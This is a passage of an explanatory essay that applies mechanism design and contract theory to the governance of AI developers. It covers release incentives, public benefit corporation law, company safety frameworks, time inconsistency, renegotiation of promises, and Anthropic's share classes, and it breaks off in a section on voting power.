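# Mechanism design for governance structures at AI developer companies

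## Why an AI company's safety promises are hard to keep

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with choosing rules. People follow their own interests under any rules, so the designer looks for rules that make those interests lead to the desired outcome. Economists have used it for auctions, taxes and employment contracts, but its use for AI companies is newer. Several developers have promised to put safety ahead of profit, and the question is which arrangement of votes, board seats, vetoes, pay and inspection would make them keep that promise even when breaking it would be more profitable.

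### One release decision

Suppose a company has finished a model and expects to earn $10 billion more by releasing it now than by holding it back. A few days before launch, its testers find ambiguous signs that the model could help an ordinary criminal hack into hospitals and power grids. More testing would take months, and rivals are close behind.

An AI developer will sometimes delay its own work for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. Within two weeks, it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

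A company that delays a model can lose customers to its competitors. Astra later went on sale, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts it among the reasons growth slowed that summer at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was still $16.8 billion, about $183 million a day. Delaying a new model puts only part of that at risk, since the older models keep selling. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that a company benefits from every extra week its best model is on the market, while more weeks of testing give its safety researchers more confidence.

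Releasing a risky model can be profitable for a company's owners on average even when it leaves the owners and the public, taken together, worse off. Let *V* be the extra profit from release, *p* the probability that the model causes a disaster, *L* what the disaster would cost the owners, and *H* what it would cost everyone else. On average, the owners gain from release if *V* > *pL*. Leaving aside the model's benefits to its users, owners and public together gain only if *V* > *p*(*L* + *H*). Suppose *V* = $10 billion, *p* = 2 percent, *L* = $200 billion and *H* = $1 trillion. The owners then gain an average of $6 billion (10 − 0.02 × 200), while owners and public together lose an average of $14 billion (10 − 0.02 × 1,200). Economists call a cost like *H*, which falls on people who had no part in the decision, an externality. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*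 (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) calls AI safety "one giant negative externality".

Owners sometimes have a selfish reason not to release a model. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day on the stock market. If the disaster would wipe out a company of that size, *pL* is about $25 billion, and even entirely selfish owners would hold the model back. Self-interest therefore gives some protection against disasters that investigators could trace to the company and would ruin it. It gives much less protection against harm that is spread thinly, hard to trace to one model, or greater than the company's value.

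### Who wants what

The size of a stake affects how much its holder gains from release, but not whether they gain. In the example, a person with 1 percent of the company gains $60 million on average, and a person with $10 million of stock in a company worth $1 trillion gains $60,000.

Investors have the most obvious interest, because their losses in a disaster are limited to what they put in, while their potential profit is unlimited. Anthropic sold investors 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in November, or about $93.5 billion of stock (Anthropic, 2026). After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company, and other investors and current and former employees together held 47 percent.

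Employees at these companies are investors too, because much of their pay comes as stock. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Cameron cites outside estimates that the listing made nearly all of them millionaires on paper, and that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million. An engineer who raises an alarm about a model may lower the value of their own stock and their colleagues' stock. But many employees joined because they worry about AI, and they know more about the danger than any investor does.

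Founders hold stock as well, and *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge weakens their financial incentive but doesn't reverse it, because a higher share price also means a larger donation. Founders can also have a non-financial motive. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute told Time that Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up at the frontier, on the theory that good safety research needs leading models. A founder who believes this, or who simply trusts rivals less, can favour a risky release for unselfish reasons. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley sincerely think their work is good for humanity but may not ask how anyone would measure that. Rules that only remove the financial incentive would leave this bias in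 place.

The incentives of directors, who supervise the company, are less clear. A director without stock gains nothing directly from a release and would share the blame for a disaster, so should favour caution. But whoever appoints directors can usually replace them, and staff and investors can put pressure on them by threatening to leave, as they did when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Many directors of the charity that controls OpenAI also sit on the board of the business. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026) that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

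The public bears *H* and has no vote. It would also receive most of the benefit of a good model, such as cheaper services or better medicine, so it loses out when a company holds back a harmless model. The public therefore wants correct decisions, which are harder to design for than cautious ones.

### The parts of a company

A share is a unit of ownership that entitles its holder to part of the company's profits and usually to a vote, though a company can issue shares that carry only one of the two. Shareholders elect the directors who form the board. The board approves budgets, executive pay and large decisions such as a sale, and it hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that investors in young companies commonly insist on board seats because of these powers. These investors also tend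 to buy preferred shares, which carry extra privileges such as payment ahead of other owners.

The charter is the company's founding document, formally called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. It must state the company's purpose, but under the Delaware Code an ordinary company can simply write that it will engage in any lawful activity.

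Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty on behalf of someone else. In an ordinary Delaware company, they owe it to the shareholders as a group. They may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means to increase the company's long-term value for its owners, a rule Vice Chancellor Cook restated in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* In practice, courts rarely second-guess business decisions, so a cautious board still has room to delay a product.

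OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen a different form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The subchapter sets no weights for these interests, and the directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

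A shareholder who does sue has to overcome a safe harbour, which treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning stock does not by itself make a PBC director "interested" in the balancing decision. A director with a very valuable shareholding can therefore vote to release the model in the example and still claim the protection.

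Cook's case shows how strong that protection is. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, needed cash quickly. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of disinterested directors approved the deal without one. The shareholders who sued argued that nothing in the record showed the committee had balanced any interests. Cook dismissed the suit because the shareholders had to plead facts to support their claim and hadn't demanded the company's records, as they could have.

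The PBC form does make a large difference when control of the company is for sale. Directors of an ordinary company must then seek the best price, but Cook held that this duty does not bind the directors of a PBC, so they can turn down a rich buyer whom they do not trust with the technology. In daily decisions about releasing models, the form mostly gives directors discretion. Israel told Time that it is "a flexibility, not a mandate." McDonnell and Rozenshtein are harsher, and argue that a company could use the public as a pretext while pursuing profit and that little in the form would stop it. Both descriptions fit the statute, which lets a board either hold a model back or release it.

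### What the companies have promised

The PBC form leaves the decision open, so developers make their more specific promises in documents they write for themselves. From here on, "safety commitment" means a company's stated promise to limit, delay or safeguard AI development or release under given conditions.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a few capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. An internal advisory group reviews the risks and safeguards, then recommends to OpenAI's leaders whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The 2025 version was looser than its predecessor. OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released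 something similar. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the company replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, the new text says Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a significant lead, or strong evidence that its competitors were taking robust precautions, but would "not necessarily" delay if competitors were not taking such precautions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, also has rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

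Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a conventional corporation. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. The company promises to complete a written case that the risk is manageable before publicly releasing any model that reaches one of these levels.

All three companies set their own thresholds, run their own tests and can revise their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have each loosened an earlier commitment this way. They may have acted in good faith, since the first thresholds were partly guesses about technology that did not yet exist. Still, the text of a promise is weak evidence of what the company will do when *V* is large.

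### Rules that suit the players

A mechanism is a set of rules for who may act, what they may do, and what follows from each combination of actions. The designer chooses the rules, and the parties then choose their actions, often knowing things the designer does not. Whether the rules work depends on two conditions. The rules must be incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best for itself by acting as the designer intended. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced this term in 1972. The rules must also meet the participation constraint, meaning that each party whose cooperation the arrangement needs does at least as well inside it as outside.

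Suppose only one tester learns whether a model is dangerous, and half of all models are. The company releases any model the tester reports as safe. If a dangerous model is released, the harm has a one-in-four chance of coming to light. A rival would pay the same tester $600,000 a year. The board wants honest reports and must choose among three pay rules for a year in which the tester examines one model.

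| Pay rule | Model is dangerous, tester admits it | Model is dangerous, tester reports "safe" | Honest tester's average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 salary, $400,000 bonus on release | $300,000 | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| The same, with a $2 million fine if harm comes to light | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| $600,000 salary, no bonus, same fine | $600,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |

With a bonus and no fine, a tester earns more by lying, so the rule is not incentive-compatible. Adding the fine makes honesty the better choice, but an honest tester then earns only $500,000 on average and leaves for the rival. The flat salary with the fine meets both conditions, because the tester does better by being honest and has no reason to leave.

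It does so only because this tester is never wrong. A real tester is often unsure, and under the flat salary he loses nothing by reporting danger but risks $2 million by reporting that a model is safe. His safest course is to call every model dangerous. The board would then get warnings whether or not the facts justified them, and would soon start ignoring them.

The participation constraint has already shaped the industry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and hoped to fund itself through donations. The donations fell short, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares in its profits, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that investors could buy into. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that for-profit rivals can lure away engineers with higher pay or faster work. A structure that enforces safety promises strictly but drives away investors and staff will end up governing a company with little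 influence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to avoid this by taking investors' money while giving a body outside the ordinary shareholders power over the board.

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

Anthropic is a Delaware PBC whose shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026. According to its pre-listing *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of the board. The trust elects three of the seven directors on its own, Ortutay reports, and the shareholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who needs the consent of a board committee that the founders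 are expected to control.

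## When a promise binds the people who made it

An outside body like the OpenAI Foundation or the Long-Term Benefit Trust matters most when a company wants to break a promise it made sincerely. A company can come to want this even if no one lied or changed their values, and economists explained why in the 1970s.

### Worth making, then worth breaking

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account, which is about governments. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build levees there. If people believe the announcement, they build their houses elsewhere. But people can work out that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build on the plain, and the government builds the levees. The government isn't short-sighted, and its goals stay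 the same throughout, but the plan that was best at the start is no longer best once the houses are there. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

A little algebra shows where the two choices part. Let π be the later policy, *x* what other people do beforehand, and *S* the value of the outcome to the policymaker. People act on the policy they expect, so *x* depends on π. In a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's model, the best plan satisfies

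∂*S*/∂π + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/dπ) = 0.

By the time the policy is due, *x* has already happened. A policymaker who then does whatever is best sets only the first term to zero. The second term, which measures how the promise changed the behaviour of people who relied on it, no longer affects the decision.

An AI company can be in the same position. Suppose that promising to delay any dangerous model brings in staff and goodwill worth $3 billion, and that there is a one-in-five chance the company will have to keep the promise, at a cost of $5 billion. The promise is worth making, because its average cost is only $1 billion. But if the dangerous model does arrive, the company will already have the $3 billion and can save $5 billion by breaking its word. Engineers who foresee this will ignore the promise when they choose an employer, so the company never gets the $3 billion. It would be $2 billion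 better off on average if it could bind itself to keep the promise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also concludes that a company that sincerely wants to put safety first cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement.

A company may also drop a promise because it has learned something, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether that is the reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the company's original promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what the whole industry should do and adds that the company "cannot commit" to doing it alone. The company argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who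 follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Competition was hardly a surprise, though. When Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in February, it said it had recognised from the start that one company probably couldn't achieve some of the later safeguards, and had hoped governments would be helping by then. If the 2023 promise had included an exception for safeguards that one company couldn't achieve alone, it would have been easier to keep but less impressive.

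Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework under pressure in August 2026, as Astra neared the top cybersecurity threshold. Time inconsistency would predict this timing, but a rewrite can tighten rules as well as loosen them, and OpenAI was also adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

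### What makes a breach unprofitable

Let *G* be the gain from breaking a promise, *L* the penalty, and *p* the chance that the company is caught and penalised. (Here *L* and *p* describe the penalty, and no longer the disaster itself.) A company that cares only about its average profit keeps the promise when

*p* × *L* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a company would gain $5 billion by breaking its promise and would face a $10 billion penalty with probability *p*. The average penalty exceeds the gain only if *p* is above 0.5. The company therefore breaks its promise if *p* is 0.3, which makes the average penalty $3 billion, but keeps it if *p* is 0.6, which makes the average penalty $6 billion.

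A company is penalized for a breach only if somebody notices it and somebody with the power to punish it does so. If inspectors notice 80 percent of breaches and enforcers act on 75 percent of those, the probability of a penalty, *p*, is 0.6. If enforcers act on only 37.5 percent, *p* falls to 0.3. Better inspection can't make the promise binding in that case, because even perfect inspectors would raise *p* only to 0.375.

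A larger penalty would also help, but no one can take more from a company than it has, and the gain from breaking a promise tends to grow with the company. A fine that deterred the company when it was small can therefore fail to deter it later. If release is worth $10 billion, a $10 billion penalty deters only when punishment is certain.

The condition also has to hold for the people who make the decision. An executive with 1 percent of the stock gains $50 million from the $5 billion breach and loses $100 million if the company is penalised, so the tipping point is still 0.5. If the executive also gets a $100 million bonus for shipping the model, they gain $150 million from the breach and can lose at most $100 million, so no value of *p* is high enough to deter them. The threat of dismissal makes a breach less attractive, because the executive would lose something that the other shareholders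 wouldn't.

For the promises AI companies have made voluntarily, *p* looks low. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent. On the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so some of those 11 may have excellent security that they don't discuss. But outsiders can't punish a company for neglecting security if they can't tell whether it has.

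*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when a developer's internal safety governance fails, no external mechanism takes over. This fairly describes a safety policy that a company writes, interprets and revises by itself, but it is too strong for OpenAI, which gave undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025.

### Who can waive it

Suppose a contract requires a company to forfeit $10 billion if it releases a model before finishing its tests, and only the shareholders may enforce this. If early release later turns out to be worth $5 billion to them, they will waive the penalty, and *p* is zero however good the inspectors are. Economists call this renegotiation, which means changing or waiving a promise because everyone whose consent is needed prefers the change. The public benefit corporation has the same weakness, since only shareholders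 can sue over how its directors balance profit against the public interest.

Renegotiation is often a good thing. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of an entrepreneur who controls a failing project but owns only 10 percent of it. Continuing the project would waste $200 but give the entrepreneur personal satisfaction worth $100. The entrepreneur bears only $20 of the waste, so without a deal the project continues. The investor, who would lose the other $180, can offer a payment to close it down. The entrepreneur needs at least $80, the investor will pay up to $180, and any price in between leaves both better off.

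That bargain works because everyone who stands to lose takes part in it. When a company bargains over a safety promise, the public stands to lose most but takes no part. Suppose a charity holds the right to enforce the promise. It owns 10 percent of the company and regards a breach as a $1 billion setback to its cause. Its share of the $5 billion gain is only $0.5 billion, so it refuses to waive the promise. But the other owners stand to gain $4.5 billion and can offer the charity a $2 billion donation. If it accepts, the charity is $1.5 billion ahead by its own estimate, the other owners are $2.5 billion ahead, and the public bears any risk that the charity's $1 billion estimate left out.

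The right to enforce a promise must belong to someone who loses from the breach and cannot be bought off. Few people meet both conditions. A public official commits a crime by taking the company's money, but may have little to lose personally if the company breaks its word. A trustee with no financial stake neither gains nor loses from a breach, and may not want a long fight with people they know and like. Forbidding payments won't stop a company from offering other things people value, such as a grant to a favourite cause. Anyone who can amend a promise can also waive it by amendment, so it matters who must consent to amendments.

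After Elon Musk sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita asked who has the reasons, incentives and power to enforce a promise of safe AI. He thinks a company's planners should give outsiders legal powers and a strong motive to use them, much as planners already use money to align outsiders with commercial goals. He concedes that the problem may have no solution.

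A company can also abandon a promise gradually, without any formal waiver. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term amoral drift for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company that it plans to run in a dirtier, more profitable way. Each small shareholder knows that one holding won't decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and make the company dirtier themselves. Directors also tend to believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, which pushes them the same way even without a bidder.

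*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that both companies protected themselves against shareholders but left themselves open to "superstakeholders", meaning employees paid in equity and big technology suppliers with a share in future profits. A company that can't run without its engineers may have to negotiate with them over waiving a safety promise, even though no charter gives them a vote. Their stock gives them a reason to want the waiver.

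### What no contract can list

Even a longer and stricter contract can't cover every situation. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, built their theory on this observation. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), explains the theory with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant and the mine sign a contract for many years of coal. Ten years in, the ash content of the coal turns out to matter, and the contract doesn't cover it. The mine may deliver cheap, high-ash coal, and it can charge the plant heavily for anything better because hauling coal from elsewhere would be very expensive.

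The plant could have avoided this by buying the mine. An owner has the legal power to decide anything about an asset that no contract has settled in advance, which Hart calls a residual control right, or a control right for short. The owner can also dismiss a manager who disobeys. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) similarly defines a decision right as a party's right to choose from an allowed set of decisions. A veto over releases is a narrow decision right, because its holder can only approve or reject a release.

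Moving a control right can weaken the incentives of whoever gives it up. A mine manager who owns the mine can carry out a good idea and keep the profit. After selling the mine and becoming an employee, the manager needs the new owner's permission and may lose much of the benefit, so has less reason to look for ideas. Hart therefore argues that the best owner is whoever's effort matters most. He adds that buying the mine achieves little if nobody else can run it, since an irreplaceable manager can demand a huge raise for switching to cleaner coal.

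His other example, private prisons, is closer to AI safety because outsiders suffer when quality falls. Governments' contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, but Hart and two co-authors argued that they specify too little about the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards without breaking its contract, which harms prisoners and the public. Hart notes that a nonprofit operator would be less tempted to do this, but it could still lower quality and spend the savings on higher salaries.

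An AI company's safety policy has gaps of the same kind. In 2023, Anthropic wrote detailed rules for the safety levels it expected soon and deliberately left the later ones largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what models at those levels would need. Large language models were essentially chat programs then. Within three years they were writing and running code and carrying out long tasks on their own.

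Vague wording also creates gaps. Musk's suit relied on an alleged agreement to develop advanced AI "for the public benefit when applicable", and Tallarita points out that the board would decide when it was applicable. He argues that no contract can specify which chief executive to hire or when to fire her, and that a company bound by too many fixed rules could not compete at the frontier. When a contract doesn't settle a question, the safety of a model depends on who holds the control right.

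### Control that moves with the evidence

It doesn't have to be the same person in all circumstances. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied an entrepreneur with an idea but no money, and an investor with money who cares only about profit. The project yields cash *V* and a private benefit *B*, such as pride or reputation, which only the entrepreneur enjoys. An entrepreneur who owns a fraction θ of the cash wants to maximise *B* + θ*V*. The investor wants to maximise *V*, and the two together do best by maximising *B* + *V*.

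In Hart's example, the entrepreneur gets 10% of the project's returns (θ = 0.1) and a private benefit worth $100 (*B*) from keeping it going. If continuing wastes $200, they should close the project, but only the investor would choose to. If continuing wastes $80, they should keep it going, but only the entrepreneur would choose to. In the second case, the entrepreneur would pay the investor up to $92 to continue, and the investor would accept anything above $72, but the entrepreneur has no money. Bargaining therefore can't fix every mistake, so it matters who has control.

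Aghion and Bolton solve this by naming an event in the contract, such as very low earnings, that both sides can verify. The entrepreneur runs the project until the event occurs, and then the investor takes over. The two sides choose the event so that the investor expects to recover the original investment, because the investor would not join otherwise. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting: a comment* later showed that their main result needs an additional condition.

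Venture capital contracts often shift control when a specified event occurs, so nobody has to prove that the founder broke a promise. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 investments in 119 young companies. The investors could often take control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and founders gained control as their companies did better.

For an AI company, the event could be a safety test result. In the earlier example, releasing the model would earn $10 billion but could cause a disaster that would cost the owners $200 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 percent when a test gives a warning and 0.1 percent when it doesn't. The overseer is judged only on harm, so they never approve a release.

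| Test result | Owners' average gain from release | Owners and public together | Company in control | Overseer in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | $9.8 billion | $8.8 billion gain | Releases | Holds back |
| Warning | $6 billion | $14 billion loss | Releases | Holds back |

If one model in four sets off a warning, permanent company control is worth an average of $3.1 billion per model to the owners and the public combined. Permanent overseer control is worth nothing, because the overseer never releases a model. If the company decides until a warning arrives and the overseer decides afterwards, the average is $6.6 billion.

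The advantage depends on how accurate the test is. If it misses half of the dangerous models and wrongly flags a third of the safe ones, shifting control is worth only about $2.7 billion, less than leaving the company in charge throughout. A better-informed overseer who could recognise false alarms would recover some of the difference.

The safety policies at OpenAI and Anthropic use half of this design. Crossing a threshold changes what the company is supposed to do, but the company still makes the decision. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI ran the assessment itself, and under its framework the company's leaders still decide on deployment. Outside that framework, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can also halt a release.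 At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approves the relevant development and deployment decisions, according to the company.

Venture capital contracts usually take control from founders when a company does badly. An AI company that lost control for developing a dangerous capability would be losing it for doing well, because such a capability is usually also a commercial success. Venture contracts rarely transfer control when a company does well, and Hart suggests this may be because founders have little reason to work hard for a success that gets them replaced. He adds that a founder in that position might doctor the accounts to make a good year look bad. An AI company might similarly test its models too gently, or split one large advance into several releases that each stay under the threshold. The party that would lose control if a test found a dangerous capability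 should therefore not be the one running it.

### What the models leave out

These examples all put a dollar value on everything. Aghion and Bolton can add *B* to *V* because the entrepreneur's satisfaction has a cash equivalent that both sides know. There is no agreed figure for a small chance of mass death, or for the medicines a delayed model might have helped discover. Two overseers with the same evidence and equally good motives could weigh these differently, and a contract that requires them to serve humanity won't settle their disagreement.

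People also disagree honestly about the risk. In the release example, owners and the public together break even when the chance of disaster is about 0.8 percent. A director who puts it at 0.5 percent calculates an average gain of $4 billion from release, while a colleague who puts it at 2 percent calculates an average loss of $14 billion. If the director votes to waive a safety promise, the colleague will call it a breach and the director will call it correcting an outdated rule. A penalty would punish a sincere optimist the same as someone who wants the money, and a harsh one may push both towards blocking safe models.

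The hardest gap to fill involves facts that insiders can see but cannot prove to a court. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed a solution in 1999, which Hart explains with the coal mine. Suppose the mine's manager says that clean coal costs $60 a ton to dig, but the plant believes it costs $40. The plant may challenge her. She then pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to sell at $50. She would accept only if she had lied about her costs, and the plant then collects the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine of its own for a false challenge. Neither side gains by lying, and the court never has to learn what coal costs. One objection is that either side might collude with the third party. Hart also knew of no real contract that used such a scheme eighteen years after the paper, and he had concluded that people are not as rational as it requires.

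The scheme also works only if both sides already know the truth, and an AI developer may not know it. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological weapons risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

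A court would struggle to enforce a promise that depends on evidence like this, and a contract that transfers control only once a danger is proven might never transfer it. A director or trustee with a standing veto can act on a suspicion without having to prove it. That freedom also lets them block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, so the protection depends on who holds the veto.

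## Who elects and removes the directors

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and have votes in proportion to their shares. An investor with more than half the shares can usually fill the whole board and replace any director who defies them.

An AI company's safety commitment is meant to hold even when breaking it would make the shareholders richer. If the shareholders choose the directors, the commitment will probably fail once most of them stop supporting it. Hart and Zingales's work on amoral drift shows that it can also fail while most of them still support it.

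### Why shareholders who care still sell

Suppose a million people each own one share of an AI company, and two buyers want control. One would keep the company's safety commitments and offers $100 a share. The other offers $110 because it expects higher profits from dropping those commitments. Both will pay cash for every share that owners want to sell them, and whoever buys more than half takes control.

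Each shareholder cares about safety enough to give up $30 to keep the less scrupulous buyer out. But one share almost never decides who wins. If the chance that it does is one in a thousand, selling to the less scrupulous buyer earns the shareholder an extra $10 and does, on average, harm that the shareholder values at 3 cents. All million shareholders can make the same calculation, so the less scrupulous buyer gets the company.

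Let *g* be the extra money from the higher bid, *m* what a shareholder would pay to prevent the harm, and *q* the chance that one holding decides the outcome. A shareholder takes the higher bid when

*g* > *qm*.

With a million small shareholders, *q* is close to zero and almost any *g* is enough.

The outcome is different if the shareholders vote on which buyer gets the whole company. A shareholder then receives the extra $10 only if the less scrupulous buyer wins, and one vote affects that only when it is decisive. The condition for voting for that buyer becomes *qg* > *qm*, which simplifies to *g* > *m*. Since $10 is less than $30, everybody votes for the careful buyer. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on more of a company's policies.

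A shareholder vote doesn't help if most shareholders would rather have the $10. It also doesn't help if none is held, and a bidder can always bypass a vote by offering shareholders cash directly. But a founder with 40 percent of the shares can often decide the outcome, which is one argument for leaving control with a few people who care about the mission.

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, and Google agreed to set one up. But as the owner, Google could now choose DeepMind's directors. Google never published the names of the ethics board's members, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure.

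Google had reasons to refuse, since it was paying for a laboratory that lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis now leads most of Google's AI research and may well have more influence on safety than an ethics board would have had. But that influence comes from a job that Google gave him and can take away. When the talks failed, the founders had no board seats to fill and no shares to withhold.

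### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, 2026, and expected trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). By then it had almost completely separated voting power from economic ownership. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a body, including the election of three directors.

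| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has a single share | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
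| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which has a single share | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few limited matters |

Amazon and Google, the two largest outside owners on this list, can't vote in the general election. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which shows that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, all in Class N stock. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. Several of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing power, under contracts that give them rights their shares don't.

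Anthropic's seven founders own much less of the company than Amazon and Google do. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Class F stock still gives them control, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute that control. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep the same say in the Class F vote.

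*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the founders as Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. When most of them agree, which takes four while all seven remain, the whole 50.1 percent goes one way. If no majority forms, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders in effect make the choice. For example, if 60 percent of the Class A votes go to one candidate for director, 60 percent of the founders' votes go to that candidate too.

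This structure blocks the takeover in the earlier example for as long as the founders' share exists. The less scrupulous buyer could own every Class A share and still have only 49.9 percent of the general vote and no say over the directors the trust elects. The structure also removes a safeguard, because shareholders who thought the founders reckless couldn't vote them out.

Investors accepted the terms. Zinner calculates that the public offering and the private sale totaled about $107 billion before the underwriters took up their extra shares. Unequal votes are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's count that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A founder-controlled company with good prospects can evidently meet shareholders' participation constraint without offering them control.

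### What 50.1 percent is worth

A shareholder's percentage of the votes can differ greatly from their power over the outcome. Suppose three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes, and a decision needs more than half. Any two of them can win together and none can win alone, so the shareholder with 2 percent has as much power as each of the others.

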